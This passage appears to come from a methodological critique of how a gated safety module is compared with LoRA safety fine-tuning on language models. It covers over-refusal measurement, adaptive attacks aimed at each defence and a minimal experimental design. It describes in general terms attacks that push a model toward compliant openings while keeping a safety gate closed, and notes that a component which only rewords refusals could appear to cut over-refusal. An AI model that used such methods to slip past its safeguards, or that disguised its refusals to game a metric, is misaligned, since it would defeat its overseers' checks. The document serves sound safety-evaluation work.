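Over-refusal needs the same check. *CLEAR* counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a standard phrase such as "I cannot". A refusal worded differently would have counted as helpful, so a component that only changed the wording of refusals could appear to reduce over-refusal.

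### Attacks aimed at only one arm

A defence can look strong because nobody has tried to get around it. The hidden-state attack in *CLEAR* was optimised to make a compliant opening more likely. As the paper describes it, the attack's objective did not include lowering the gate's score, so it targeted everything the LoRA arm relied on but only part of what *CLEAR* relied on. The circuit-breaker comparison had the reverse problem, because its attacks were optimised against the new method but not against the probes.

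Each arm should face an attacker who knows how it works and tries to defeat the part it depends on. An attacker facing a gated module would try to get a harmful answer while keeping the gate closed. Plain LoRA has no gate, so its attacker can put the same effort into attacking the model itself. Both attackers should have the same access to the model, number of attempts and time to develop the attack. Computing time is a less suitable budget to match, because a slower model would face fewer attempts.

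The team should also test each arm against the attacks developed for the other. If the attacks developed for LoRA succeed against the module more often than those developed for the module, the latter were too weak and the module's measured attack success rate (ASR) is too low. Plotting ASR against the number of attempts would show whether the module stops attacks or only delays them.

Both arms also need testing against attacks that often succeed, which the original tests of Safin-1 lacked. When almost every attack fails, two defences can seem equal without having been seriously tested.

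### Which run detects which confound

| Possible explanation for the gain | Run or check that tests it |
|---|---|
| The new backbone was already safer | Both backbones without safety training |
| Any training on these examples would have worked | LoRA on the new backbone with the same data |
| The new backbone makes any safety training work better | LoRA on both backbones, and the interaction |
| The LoRA control was too small | LoRA at a quarter, one and four times the module's size |
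| The LoRA control was in the wrong layers | LoRA on all linear layers |
| The control was badly tuned | Equal searches on held-out prompts, with the best rate inside the range |
| The module had more compute | LoRA trained for longer, until its compute is equal |
| The module had extra labels | LoRA with a classifier trained on the same labels |
| Inserting the module changed the model | The module attached but untrained |
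| Training put the safety into other weights | The trained model with its module disabled |
| The module refuses more of everything | Curves over a range of strengths, compared at equal over-refusal |
| One training run was lucky | At least five seeds per arm |
| The judge misreads one arm's answers | Human labels for each arm, without the model's name |
| The attacker targeted only one arm | An attack developed for each arm and tried on both |

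### The smallest acceptable design

A small laboratory that can't run all of this can still test a narrower claim properly. To claim that a module beats LoRA on one backbone, it needs to compare the untouched model, the module, and LoRA on all linear layers at about the module's size. For both the module and LoRA, it should try four learning rates, choose one using held-out prompts, and then train with three final seeds, which makes 14 training runs in total. At *CLEAR*'s training times on Llama-3-8B, these would take about 59 hours on one GPU, and a smaller training set would take less.

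Testing needs at least 430 independent harmful prompts, the same ones for each arm, and about 1,000 harmless ones. The laboratory should test each model at several strengths, which takes no new training. People should label 100 answers per arm, drawn from both those the judge flagged and those it passed. The laboratory should also put equal effort into developing at least one attack against each arm.

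With three seeds and a standard deviation of 3 points across them, this design can reliably detect only differences of about 7 points. A smaller gain may be real, but the laboratory should report it as uncertain and give the interval. To also claim that its new backbone makes safety training more effective, the laboratory has to test the old backbone both untouched and with LoRA, which requires seven more training runs. If it can't do these runs, it should drop the claim about the backbone and keep the learning-rate searches and repeated seeds.
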